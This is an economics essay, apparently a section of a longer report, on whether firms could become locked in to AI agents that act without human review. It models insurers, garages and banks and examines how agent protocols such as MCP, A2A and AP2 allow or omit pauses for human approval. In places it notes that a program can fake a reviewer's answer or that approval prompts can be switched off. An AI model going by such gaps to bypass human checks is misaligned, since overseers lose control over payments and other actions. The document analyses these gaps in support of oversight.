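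Some groups of farmers have acted together to control pests. The Choices article *Are Community Based Approaches to Manage Herbicide Resistance Wisdom or Folly* describes joint campaigns against the pink bollworm in California and the boll weevil in the American South. The campaigns controlled the pests and saved farmers money in the long run, but took considerable time and investment. They show that farmers can coordinate across farm boundaries, but not that they would do so for IPM. Arizona cotton is a closer example. According to *Landscape considerations in pest management*, growers there have relied on sampling, thresholds and selective insecticides for over 30 years, with a community-based programme to teach the system and spread it among growers and their consultants.

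Scott put a figure on the loss from the coal wagons, but the size of the loss is the weak point of the pest control case, where the mechanism is much better documented. Cochran, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Integrated Pest Management Programs*, warns that despite plenty of enthusiasm for IPM, the evidence may be "less than convincing" without concrete economic analysis. Part of the harm from pesticides also falls on people's health and the environment. This externality would exist even if farms' choices of pest control didn't affect each other, so it isn't evidence of lock-in among farmers.

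A similar mechanism could affect human review if other firms' agents made it useless. For an insurer, the equivalent of neighbouring farms would be the garages and banks it deals with. Their agents could cancel a repair booking before the insurer's claims handler had read the file, though this would be a less direct effect than drifting pesticide killing a ladybird. The number of such partners, and whether they would have to change together, would then matter a great deal.

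### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design became dominant because of Cold War politics. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and the US government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly, so there was little time to look for the best design. Each new reactor then added to the experience with light water, so it was rational to choose it again.

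Cowan gives scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have become better with the same amount of development. But they never got that development, so nobody can measure the loss. Liebowitz and Margolis raise this problem about electric cars, which might have excellent batteries by now if manufacturers had worked on them since 1900. They call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that nobody can prove or refute them.

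The objection is sound, but it also means that a lack of measured losses is weak evidence that no losses occurred. If software companies spent ten years improving agents that act without human review and did little work on reviewed ones, buyers would correctly judge the unreviewed agents to be better at that point, but nobody could tell how good the reviewed agents might have been with more work.

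### Where lock-in is most plausible

The coal wagons and pest control are stronger cases of lock-in than the keyboard, mainly because an adopter could gain little by switching alone. A large employer could have retrained its typists and measured the result within months. But a railway that bought some modern wagons would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone, and a farmer surrounded by farms that sprayed pesticides could not benefit from integrated pest management (IPM) at any reasonable price.

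Divided ownership makes this worse. Better wagons would have saved the railways money, but the collieries owned many of the old ones, so any change required a deal between them. That requirement ended when the state took over both. Farmland is divided too, since no farmer owns a whole district. Sony and JVC, by contrast, each owned a video system, so they could sign up partners, cut prices and lengthen the tapes.

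Rules can also protect the old arrangement. The compensation railways had to pay made scrapping a wagon more expensive for them than for the country. No such rule kept QWERTY in place, and converting a typewriter cost only about five dollars in the 1930s. Lock-in can happen without rules, since drifting pesticide and insects cause it in Cowan and Gunby's account. But rules can keep an industry stuck even after the technical causes of the lock-in are gone.

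These cases are weak evidence of how often lock-in happens, because economists chose to study them for looking like lock-in, and nobody has checked a random sample of technologies. The critics are probably right that most supposed examples look weaker when examined closely, as the keyboard did. But if Scott's estimates are roughly right, the case of the coal wagons shows that a large and lasting loss is possible.

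### Which of the critics' conditions would have to fail

Foresight matters mostly before an industry gets stuck. Insurers that expect to regret replacing their claims handlers could insist, before replacing them, that contracts with garages allow a day for a human decision. Once insurers want human review back, a lack of foresight no longer explains why they don't have it, so something else must be preventing them from bringing it back.

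An industry would stay without human review, then, only if a firm gained too little from restoring it alone. An insurer that can hold large payments for a day, annoying some garages, resembles McCloskey's company with 3,000 typists, because it can try the change and keep it if it pays. If the garages' agents treat a held payment as a refusal and send the car away, the insurer is more like the farmer whose neighbors spray.

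*Promotion would have to fail too*. Software vendors, the largest insurers and trade associations could try to persuade other firms to adopt human review, and the critics would expect one of them to find it profitable. No company owns the practice, which makes the profit harder to collect. But nobody owns IPM either, and Arizona's cotton growers adopted it. The critics' argument would fail only if the gains were spread so thinly, or the firms that had to agree were so numerous, that no organiser could recover the cost.

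Finally, *the full cost of changing together would have to exceed what the firms would gain*, or fall on firms that gained little. Contracts and regulations could raise that cost. For instance, a payment network that fined members for slow responses would make human review expensive even for firms whose customers wanted it. Liebowitz and Margolis might conclude that an industry in this position was right not to change. But the firms would still lack the review they wanted, and it would be worth asking who had set the fine and whether it could be dropped.

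Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), critics of the lock-in argument, found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but they acknowledge that less is known outside markets. Their claim therefore doesn't cover public hospitals, courts or benefit offices. An insurer stuck with agents it no longer wants can hope that somebody will see a profit in helping it, while a benefit office may have to wait for its ministry to act.

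## When would review stay out although firms want it back?

If one insurer brings back its claims handler while other firms do not, it gains whatever her checks save but loses something in its dealings with each partner that will not wait for her. A small model shows how these two amounts determine whether review returns. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real industry.

### A worked model

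In a hypothetical industry, insurers, garages and banks use agents that deal with one another. A share *s* of these firms uses the low-oversight design, and each of them gets 10 + 6*s* from it. The 10 is the design's own value, such as the wages it saves, and the 6*s* comes from partners whose agents also settle matters in seconds. Each firm using the reviewed design gets 8 + 6(1 − *s*), because a firm whose staff check payments gains from partners that leave time for checking. As in Arthur's model, each adopter makes a design more valuable to others, but here firms can switch designs later.

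At first the low-oversight design is the better choice. If all firms use it, each gets 16, compared with 14 if they all used the reviewed design. Then the agents make some costly errors that a person would have caught, and the reviewed design's own value rises from 8 to 12. (Cutting the other design's value from 10 to 6 would change none of the comparisons.)

If every firm now used the reviewed design, each would get 18, but they all still use the low-oversight design and get 16. An insurer that switched alone would get only 12, because none of its partners would wait for its claims handler. It would lose 4, even though each firm would gain 2 if they all switched.

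A firm that changes designs also pays for new software and training, say 1, counted over the same period as the payoffs. The table shows what happens as more firms return to review.

| Share of firms back on review | A firm that has returned gets, after the switching cost | A firm on the low-oversight design gets |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 11 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 5/12 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
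| 1/2 | 14 | 13 |
| 5/6 | 16 | 11 |
| almost all | 17 | 10 |

A joint move sustains itself once more than 5/12 of the firms take part, because each remaining firm then does better by following. At 5/12, however, the movers get 13.5, less than their original 16, and they exceed 16 only when more than 5/6 of the industry has moved. An alliance of half the firms could therefore lead the other half to follow, provided its members could bear a loss of 2 each until the others joined.

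An attempt to bring review back can also stall. If returning to the low-oversight design costs another 1, no firm gains by switching in either direction while between 1/4 and 5/12 of firms use review. The industry stays split, and every firm earns around 14 before switching costs, which is less than it would earn if all firms used either one of the designs.

With a switching cost above 2, each firm would lose more than it gained if all of them brought review back together. Liebowitz and Margolis would then be right that the industry is making no mistake by staying without it.

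### How bad the errors have to be

In the model, the reviewed design's own advantage is 2 (12 minus 10). With a switching cost of 1, firms gain from returning together if this advantage is above 1. A firm returns alone only if it is above 7, because it would also give up 6 in benefits from its partners. Between 1 and 7, firms want review back but do not restore it. Lock-in can therefore persist when errors are several times as costly as those that would justify a joint return, though bad enough errors would lead firms to return without coordinating.

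Real firms differ in how much they would gain from review, and those with the most to gain would return first. Hila recalls how the economist Thomas Schelling explained such cascades. At a party where nobody is dancing, one brave guest is enough to draw in a few others, who are enough to draw in the more cautious. Suppose the advantage of review is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 8. The one firm in eight with an advantage above 7 would return even if no others did. This lowers the advantage other firms need to 5.5, which brings nearly a third of the industry back. The threshold then falls to 3.25 and after that below zero, at which point every firm returns. If the advantage ranged from 0 to 6 instead, no firm would start, even though the average firm would gain 3 from review before the switching cost.

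The model also assumes that every firm deals with every other. In practice an insurer deals with particular garages and banks, and what they use matters far more to it than what the industry uses. If it has twelve equally important partners, it gains by returning to review only once six of them use it. A town's insurers and garages might therefore return to review together while the rest of the country continued without it.

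The assumption that the benefit grows in a straight line is another simplification. If the first few compatible partners matter most, returning to review is easier. For example, if the benefit grew with the square root of the share, returning firms would exceed their original 16 once they made up about 69% of the industry, instead of 83%.

### Returns to agents and returns to low oversight

The example so far assumes that a firm using review gains nothing from partners on the low-oversight design. Some of those partners might accommodate it, for instance by holding a repair slot for an hour while the claims handler reads the file. Suppose a firm using review keeps a fraction *k* of the benefit from low-oversight partners. An insurer that returns to review alone then gets 12 + 6*k* − 1, which is more than 16 if *k* exceeds 5/6.

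Fewer firms also have to return to review together when matching their partners' design matters less. If firms keep half the benefit of working with partners on the other design, a joint return sustains itself at 1/3 of the industry instead of 5/12. If they keep four-fifths, 1/12 is enough.

Now suppose the benefit of 6 depends on how many firms use agents of any kind and is the same for both designs. An insurer on the low-oversight design still gets 16. If it alone switches back to review, it gets 18, or 17 after the switching cost, so it switches back whatever its partners do. The lock-in disappears, even though agents have the same increasing returns as before.

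Increasing returns therefore keep human review out only if they favour agents that do not wait for people. If wider adoption makes models cheaper, or gives more employees practice in briefing an agent, firms with and without review both benefit. That may make it hard for an insurer to go back to paper files, but it doesn't stop the insurer from adding an approval step. A partner's five-second deadline, by contrast, penalises only the firm that stops to check.

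Rapid adoption of agents is therefore poor evidence of lock-in to low oversight. But lock-in can occur even if only a small part of the benefit favours low oversight. In the model, review has an advantage of 2, and switching reduces it to 1, so a firm won't return to review alone if more than 1 of the 6 favours low oversight.

### Firms that agree and still do not move

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms would make a change they all want if they had identical preferences and complete information.

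Suppose the firms in the worked model decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and collect their payoffs when all have decided. If every earlier firm has returned to review, the last firm gets 17 by returning and about 10 by staying without review, so it returns. The second-to-last firm can predict this, so it also returns if all the firms before it have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first firm knows that if it returns, all the others will follow. It gets 17 by returning and at most 16 by staying without review, so it returns.

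This chain breaks if firms are unsure what the others want. In Farrell and Saloner's analysis, incomplete information can produce excess inertia. In the worked model, an insurer that moves first gains 1 if all the others follow and loses 5 if none do, so it should move first only if it thinks the chance that they will follow is above 5/6. If every insurer privately wants review back but puts that chance at one half, none will move first.

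An insurer is more likely to try bringing review back if the trial is easy to reverse. If it can abandon the attempt quickly for another 1, it loses 2 instead of 5 when the attempt fails, and a two-in-three chance of being followed is enough to justify the attempt. Communication also helps, and Farrell and Saloner consider how far it can overcome the problem. Insurers that want review have a reason to tell each other so. But a firm loses nothing by promising to follow, and one that expects to profit from low oversight for another year might promise and then delay.

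Even perfect information may not be enough for firms to switch when the change takes years. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) considered industries with an installed base in which the transition to a new standard must be gradual. Early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary cost of being incompatible with everyone else.

Suppose firms keep each system for ten years, and a tenth of them replace theirs each year. They can change designs at no extra cost when they replace, and the payoffs are now annual. If every firm chooses review when its turn comes, the first tenth gets a total of 153 over the life of its new systems, compared with 160 if everyone had stayed on the low-oversight design. The second tenth gets about 158 and the third about 163. The last tenth gets the full 180, because all its partners already use review. Firms due for replacement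 in the first two years would therefore prefer that no firm switched. If they buy low-oversight systems, the firms due in the third year have to switch first.

An industry can also make the opposite mistake and switch standards even though the losses outweigh the gains, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess momentum*. The switch hurts firms that still use the old standard. In the same example, the last tenth of firms loses 27 during the nine years before its turn, as partners leave the design it is still using. Early movers have no reason to take that loss into account. A rush back to review after a shocking error could therefore hurt a small garage that had just bought a new system, and a garage that foresaw such a rush might choose the reviewed design earlier than it otherwise would.

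Vendors can exploit these delays. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a new standard out permanently, and that announcing a product before it is ready can be critical to whether an innovation succeeds. In the first version of the worked model, a discount worth 2 on the low-oversight design would raise the share needed for a self-sustaining return to review from 5/12 to 7/12. The vendor would need to keep the discount only until an alliance of half the industry gave up. A vendor of reviewed agents could respond by announcing its product early, so that firms would wait before buying a system they would have to keep for ten years. Neither tactic is always harmful; for example, firms may be better off without the change that a price cut prevents.

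### Who would make the two designs compatible?

A high *k* would let insurers return one at a time, so it matters who could raise *k* and whether they would want to. The economists Katz and Shapiro give the standard analysis in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). They model several firms selling rival products to buyers who care how many other people will use each one. Buyers have to guess that number before they buy, so their expectations can decide which seller wins, as in Arthur's account.

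Compatibility makes networks larger, because the customers of all compatible products form a single network. Without it, a buyer cares only about the customers of one seller. Katz and Shapiro distinguish two ways to make products compatible. One is a common standard, which the firms must adopt jointly, so any of them can refuse. The other is an adapter, a form of gateway that one firm can build without the others' consent. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's machines.

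Sellers with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. A large network lets a seller charge more, but only while its rivals' customers can't use that network. Under full compatibility, all sellers in the model have equal sales, so the one that started with the most has the most to lose. Small sellers tend to want compatibility, sometimes even when it would make society worse off. Even as a group, sellers may fail to adopt a worthwhile standard, because part of the benefit goes to customers.

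For human review, an adapter might be a program that immediately sends a garage's agent a provisional acceptance, then confirms it after the claims handler has looked at the file. The insurer can restore review on its own if the garage's agent treats this as an answer. If the agent treats it as a refusal, the garage would have to change its own system, and the insurer would again need to seek agreement on a standard. How the agent treats it depends partly on the protocols that connect the two companies' agents.

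Katz and Shapiro's argument implies that a dominant vendor of low-oversight agents might resist such an adapter if a rival built it. A vendor that sold both designs would have much less reason to resist, because it would keep the customers who switched to review. The model covers a single period and uses simple assumptions about demand, so it gives a motive for resistance but no estimate of how often vendors would act on it. A vendor would also need a legal way to block the adapter. Strictly enforced patents make it harder to build one without the vendor's consent, and Katz and Shapiro point out that government policy can influence this.

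*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to achieve compatibility: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards organisation, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. In the worked model, decentralised adoption works only if some firms value review enough to start a cascade. Firms could also negotiate a date and all switch together, or they could follow a leader if it and its close partners made up more than 5/12 of the industry. An insurer could also run both designs, sending large payments through a claims handler and letting the rest go through unreviewed. It would then lose less by returning alone, but it would have to maintain two systems.

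Dependence on a single vendor can keep a customer's monitoring weak even when no partner obstructs it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much effort to put into preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product after buying it. Evidence of a fault is useful only if the customer can act on it, such as by leaving or obtaining compensation. High switching costs make leaving a weaker threat, so the customer monitors less and the vendor does less to prevent harm.

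In the paper's numerical example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 raises monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits reduces the harm to zero. Monitoring then falls to zero too, because the customer has nothing left to find. These numbers, like those of the worked model, follow from assumed values. The monitoring in the example happens after adoption and a program could do some of it, so it need not be human review. But the same mechanism would apply to a claims handler if the insurer could not act on what she found. Her work would be worth less to the insurer, so the reviewed design's own value in the worked model would fall below 12.

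### If quality falls as delegation spreads

Both designs in the worked model keep their own value however many firms use them. Hila doubts that this would hold for AI, and alters Arthur's payoff accordingly. In Hila's version, someone who delegates to AI gets

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people delegating, *P* is the quality of the outcome, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the gain from each additional person who does the same. At first delegation pays because it saves effort without harming quality. Past some threshold, quality falls as errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the output. Each new user still adds *r*, so people may go on delegating while the results get worse.

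Hila describes three equilibria that a society might reach. In *delegation lock-in*, people who would prefer to check their work stop because they cannot keep up with a majority that doesn't check. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority verifies its work and prevents full convergence on delegation. In *high-integrity provenance*, organisations require evidence of where work came from and reward or punish people accordingly. Hila expects that delegation lock-in could become unstable if undetected errors piled up.

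The paper is conceptual and contains no data. Hila doesn't specify how fast quality falls, where the threshold lies or how large *r* is, so the equation cannot show whether delegation would continue past the threshold. The three equilibria are plausible descriptions of where people might end up, but Hila doesn't derive them from the equation.

Falling quality can also break lock-in if review protects firms from the decline. Suppose that when every firm in the worked model uses the low-oversight design, spreading errors reduce each firm's payoff by a further 6. If review protects an insurer from these errors, the insurer gets 10 by staying with the design and still gets 11 by being the only one to leave, so it leaves. If the errors are in repair-price records that everybody uses, review may give no protection, and an insurer that leaves alone gets 5. It therefore stays, and the whole industry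 is worse off than before. Hila's equation gives only the payoff from delegating, so we also need to know what happens to people who keep checking to tell which case applies.

### An agreement that lasts and one that needs policing

Hila describes a prisoner's dilemma over delegation and a separate coordination game over whether small groups disclose their use of AI and keep records of where work came from. The insurer's problem in the worked model is also a coordination problem, but from inside an industry that has stopped reviewing, it can look almost identical to a prisoner's dilemma.

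Without the switching cost, each firm in the worked model gets 18 if all review and 16 if none do, and a firm that reviews alone gets 12. A prisoner's dilemma can have the same three payoffs, but it differs in what a firm gets if it drops review while all the others keep it. In the worked model that firm gets 10, because its partners' systems are built around checking and its speed is of little use. In a prisoner's dilemma it would get more than 18, say 20, because it saves the claims handler's wages and still benefits from dealing with careful partners.

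The remedy that would work depends on this number. If the firm would get 10, the industry only needs help returning to review. A trade association could set a date, or a fund could compensate the first firms for their losses, and once every firm had returned, none would want to leave. A regulator that fined firms for low oversight during the change could later drop the fine. If the firm would get 20, firms would start to break the same agreement as soon as it took effect. The industry would need a penalty of more than 2 for skipping review, and inspectors to impose it, for as long as it wanted to keep review.

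Hila proposes two remedies: communication that creates commitments within small groups, and rules that organisations impose from above. Communication suits a coordination problem well, and it can also help with a prisoner's dilemma if the same firms deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat. Hila cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, did better than constant defection. But tit-for-tat works only when players can see what the others did.

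Human review is hard to see from outside. A garage can tell that an insurer took an hour to approve a payment, but it can't tell whether anyone read the file. Even if an industry's problem starts as one of coordination, an insurer could later satisfy its partners by keeping the hour's delay while its claims handler approves everything unread. It would save much of the cost of checking and still get the benefits of an industry built around review, and other insurers would be tempted to do the same.

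## Do the standards that connect agents leave room for a person?

In the worked model, an insurer that went back to human review on its own lost money because its partners used a different design. In a real industry, this effect would most likely pass from one company to another through a protocol, because no firm can choose a protocol alone. A protocol is an agreed set of messages that different companies' programs use to deal with each other.

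If 20 insurers each built a separate connection to each of 300 garages, they would need 6,000 connections. With a common protocol, each of the 320 companies sets up its own side once, and every garage that joins becomes available to all 20 insurers. AI Engineer points out that a direct connection is often simpler when one application controls both sides, and that a shared protocol becomes attractive when several applications need the same service. The network effect therefore arises mainly between firms.

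A shared protocol can accommodate human review if it includes a message meaning "wait, someone is looking at this". Firms with and without review can then share one network, which is the kind of compatibility Katz and Shapiro analysed. If the only possible answers are yes, no and error, an insurer that pauses for review looks to its partners like one whose system has crashed.

### Where a person fits into a tool call

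The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools. It clearly has a large installed base, since its July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. But automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use MCP or how many of them keep a person in the process.

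*Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) describes three participants in MCP. The host is the application a person works in, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is the program that offers the tools. The server may belong to another company.

Suppose an insurer's agent has to pay a garage 4,000 through a bank's server. The client fetches the server's list of tools, and the model picks "send payment" and fills in the payee and the amount. The client sends this call to the server, which moves the money and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, and the agent carries on with the claim.

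The simplest time for a person to review a call is after the model chooses it and before the client sends it. The host shows the claims handler the payee and the amount, and the client sends the call only if she agrees. The bank's server receives nothing until then, and the call it receives is the same whether she took an hour or nobody looked. The insurer can therefore restore this kind of review on its own. It would keep nearly all the benefit of dealing with low-oversight partners, more than the five-sixths needed in the worked model, except when something expires while she reads, such as the garage's quote.

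The insurer can also limit what the agent is able to do. A server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so the insurer could let the agent draft a payment under its own login but require the handler's login to send it.

### What "SHOULD" means

According to the official tools page of the Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. The protocol's first revision had the same wording. The capital letters matter because *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines such words for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets implementers ignore an item in particular circumstances if they have valid reasons and have understood and weighed the consequences.

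A developer who, after thinking it through, lets an agent send payments without approval can therefore still claim to follow the standard. MCP also doesn't require any particular way for people to interact with tools. The host's developer decides whether an approval prompt appears, what it shows and whether anyone can switch it off. If the host has a setting for this, the employer or the user decides.

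Bradner reserves MUST for what programs need in order to work together and for limiting behaviour that could cause harm. He rules out using it to impose a method that interoperation doesn't require. A payment call works just as well without a person, so only potential harm could justify a MUST for human review in MCP. That argument would be reasonable for payments and deletions but strange for looking up the weather.

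A stricter word would also be hard to enforce, since the server can't detect whether anyone reviewed the call. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) overview did state that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" was in lower case, which by the usual convention makes it ordinary English rather than a defined requirement. Anthropic, which created MCP, has since made automated review the default in much of Claude Code. The recommendation has not kept out designs with little oversight, but a firm that wants review can cite it as a standard.

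### A question in the middle of a call

Sometimes the server's owner wants a person to confirm something, as when a bank checks that a customer means to send a large payment. MCP calls this kind of request an elicitation. The table shows how elicitation developed.

| Revision | How a server can put a question to the user | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | It cannot | Not applicable |
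| June 2025 | It sends the question while the call stays open | Applications SHOULD offer a way to decline or cancel |
| November 2025 | The same, and it can also send the user to a web page for passwords and payment details | Clients MUST offer both |
| July 2026 | It ends the call with "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the answer | Clients MUST offer both |

According to its changelog (2025), the Model Context Protocol added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question, in June 2025. The first version (2025) only recommended giving the user a way to refuse. The November revision (2025) made this compulsory, and it remains so under the current rules. The requirement applies only when a server asks a question, and it doesn't require anyone to ask one.

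The July 2026 change concerns how the server sends its question. Previously, the original request stayed open until the answer arrived (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). That is awkward for a large service, which runs many copies of the same server, any of which should be able to handle any request. Under the new method, the server returns a result labelled "input_required", with a question such as "Delete 3 files?" and a string recording how far it had got. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer and the string, so any copy of the server can finish the job.

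This makes review easier to add for the company that runs the tool. Supabase, a database company quoted in the release announcement, had wanted to ask users for confirmation but found this difficult because its servers keep no memory between calls. It can now ask before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. A bank could likewise ask for confirmation before making payments above 10,000.

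It's less certain that a person will answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows the client to collect the answer from the user "or other sources". The documentation of the AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, leaves the application to handle questions, and its sample code returns an invented user's details. That is only an example, but a real application could just as easily accept every payment without asking anyone, and the bank would receive the same "accept" it would get from a careful claims handler.

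A server also isn't allowed to send an elicitation to a client that hasn't declared support for it. The Model Context Protocol's July changelog includes an error code for callers that lack a required capability, so a bank could presumably turn away clients that don't support elicitation. If several large banks did this, agent developers would have to support it to keep their customers, and the network effect would favour human review.

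A person may also have little time to answer. The standard recommends that the string recording progress expire quickly, so that an attacker can't reuse it later. If a handler answers after lunch, her approval may come too late, and the agent would have to start the call again. That would be tolerable for a quick confirmation, but it doesn't suit a decision that takes a day.

### When the reviewer works for the other company

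An elicitation goes to the user on the calling side. If a garage's agent calls an insurer's server to get a repair approved, and the insurer wants its own claims handler to look first, an elicitation would reach the garage's staff instead. The insurer could hold the call open, but the tools page recommends that clients set time limits on calls, so the garage's client might time out before the claims handler responds.

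MCP has an optional addition for this, called Tasks. The server replies at once with a reference for the task, and the client checks back until the result is ready. According to the announcement of the release candidate of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the server decides when a call should run as a task, but the client must first have declared that it supports Tasks. The insurer can review a claim before paying the garage without anyone's help, but to make the garage wait for a decision, it needs the garage's software to support Tasks. That dependence on the garage is much closer to the situation in the worked model.

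### Adding a checkpoint later

A firm with many agents may not want to rewrite each one to restore human review. For tools that agents reach over the web, the July revision makes it easier to add review without doing so. Each request must now show the tool's name in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. A server's owner can also mark certain values, such as an amount in whole cents, to be copied into the header. An insurer could then install one program that blocks every payment above 5,000 until a claims handler releases it.

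The insurer would still have to find the handler, someone would have to build the screen on which she reads the file, and the agents would have to be able to deal with a refusal. But the change to the message format itself would be small.

### Will the pause still exist when firms want it?

An insurer that drops human review in 2026 and wants it back in 2031 depends on others having kept the messages that support review in the standard. MCP's early record wasn't reassuring, since its maintainers added a feature in March 2025 for sending requests in batches and removed it in June without a notice period.

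When a release of the Model Context Protocol marks a feature as deprecated, new systems should no longer use it, but the deprecation policy now requires it to remain available for at least twelve months. An active security risk can shorten this to 90 days. Removal is never automatic, so a deprecated feature may stay for years. According to the register of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers have not yet removed anything under the policy.

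A year's notice mainly helps companies that already use a feature. An insurer that doesn't use human review gets a warning and a chance to object, if it is paying attention. The policy also lets the maintainers deprecate a feature because hardly anyone uses it and it takes effort to maintain. This could lead to lock-in. If most companies stopped asking people questions, the standard could lose its feature for asking them, and bringing review back would then require a new one.

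For now that seems unlikely, because elicitation also handles logins and missing details, which agents will need even if nobody reviews their work. A reviewer at the receiving company depends on Tasks, which has less protection because the policy covers MCP's core specification and the July revision moved Tasks out of the core.

One approval step is already being phased out. A feature called sampling let a server use the AI model on the client's side, and users had to approve each request. According to Park, the maintainers deprecated sampling partly because it was unclear whether the server or the client was responsible for the approval screen. They suggest that servers call a model directly, which involves no user approval. An insurer would lose little, since sampling produced text rather than payments, but the change shows that an approval step can disappear in a cleanup that has little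 to do with review.

The software kits contain converters between old and new versions, which economists call gateways. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes a setting that lets new clients fall back to older servers. In the other direction, the protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes a converter, on by default, that turns the new "input_required" reply into the older kind of question when a client hasn't upgraded. A bank that starts asking for confirmation can therefore reach many customers who haven't changed anything.

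The July revision also tested how easily the industry can adopt a changed standard. It broke compatibility with earlier versions, yet software kits in four languages supported it on the day of release, and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft endorsed it. They wanted the change because it made their services easier to run at scale. A change that only reviewers wanted might get much less support.

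### When one agent deals with another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one company's agent give work to another's. According to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has run A2A since June 2025, and the protocol's supporters include Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Tyk sells related software, and the list of supporters doesn't show how widely A2A is used.

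A2A treats each piece of work as a task that can last for hours. As the engineering school VIPS explains, the receiving agent keeps the task's reference number active and sends updates, and the caller can reconnect later or be notified when the work is done. If a garage's agent asks the insurer's agent to approve a repair, the task can stay in the "working" state while the claims handler reads the file. The garage sees a slow task and doesn't need to know that a person is involved.

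The protocol also has explicit pauses. Version 1.0 has nine possible states for a task, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, including two in which the agent waits. In "input-required", it waits for information from the caller, such as a photograph of the damage. In the other, it waits for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops because restarting a payment service requires approval.

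That pause doesn't guarantee human review either. In the 2025 A2A specification, it is a wait for further credentials, such as those needed to reach another system. A program can supply these, so an agent that already held the right ones could clear the pause in a fraction of a second. Only the issuing company's rules would prevent this.

The garage can also stop waiting, since A2A includes a command for cancelling a task. The protocol therefore lets the insurer say that it needs time, but the garage decides how long to wait.

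### Buying with nobody present

Payments matter most for the insurer, because money is hard to recover once it has left the account. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for use alongside A2A and MCP. Under AP2, a buyer authorizes a purchase by signing a digital record called a mandate. If she is present, she signs for the exact items and price. She can also sign instructions in advance, such as a spending limit and a description of the goods, and the agent then completes the purchase in her absence when it finds a match.

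Whether the advance signature counts as human review depends on how specific the signed instructions are. If they name the part, the seller and the price, the buyer has examined the plan and could have changed it. But if they ask for "a suitable gearbox for under 3,000", the agent chooses the gearbox and pays for it before anyone examines the choice.

At its launch, AP2 supported both reviewed and unreviewed purchases, so a buyer could switch from giving instructions in advance to signing each basket without leaving the network. Sellers may prefer unreviewed purchases, though, because a customer who has to come back and sign may change her mind.

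### Who decides what goes into the standards

Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can publicly propose a change to MCP. The Core Maintainers decide whether to accept it, and the Lead Maintainers can veto their decision.

No single vendor owns the standard, which makes it harder for one that sells low-oversight agents to remove the pause. But the people with the strongest reason to help develop the standard are those who build and run agents. An insurer's claims department is unlikely to take part, and its policyholders are even less likely to. The improvement in how servers ask for confirmation came out of work to make MCP run on ordinary web infrastructure. That work helped review, but it could have harmed review if the easiest solution had been to drop mid-call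 questions altogether.

The pause is also spreading to other standards. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the programs in which people use them, adopted MCP's format for elicitation and also requires clear controls for declining and cancelling. Developers have more reason to support the format as more standards adopt it.

As written, these standards are closer to preserving human review than to preventing it. They don't require it where it matters, and a program can imitate the person's answer. But they include messages for asking, waiting, refusing and resuming, and MCP has more of them in 2026 than it had in 2024. A company that wants its claims handler back could use existing messages to explain the delay.

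### A pause that partners punish

Permission to pause for human review is of little use if the call times out before a person can respond. The tools page recommends time limits on calls but doesn't suggest how long they should be. A garage's developer might choose 30 seconds to protect against crashed servers, without thinking about claims handlers. If other developers copied that setting, an insurer with human review would run into the limit everywhere, even though no standard had changed and nobody had meant to exclude the insurer.

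Prices could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing a repair of 4,000 saves the insurer 80 on average after paying the handler. If garages charge 1% more to hold a slot while she decides, review still saves the insurer 40. If they charge 3% more, the insurer loses 40 and would drop the review. Under a contract, the insurer could also be fined for slow replies or lose the next customer to a faster competitor.

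Evidence of whether any of this happens would be in default settings, price lists and service contracts rather than in the protocols, and companies often keep the contracts private. The garage that drops a deal after five seconds is therefore still hypothetical. Existing terms may be generous, especially where staff still answer some of the messages.

Good evidence that there is little room for a person would be standard contracts that require replies within seconds for decisions worth thousands, higher prices for delayed confirmation, or logs showing that partners' agents treat a paused task as a refusal. An insurer could collect some of this evidence cheaply by delaying one in fifty large repair approvals by an hour and counting how many garages cancel, charge more or complain.

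## Do tools and work routines favour agents that do not wait?

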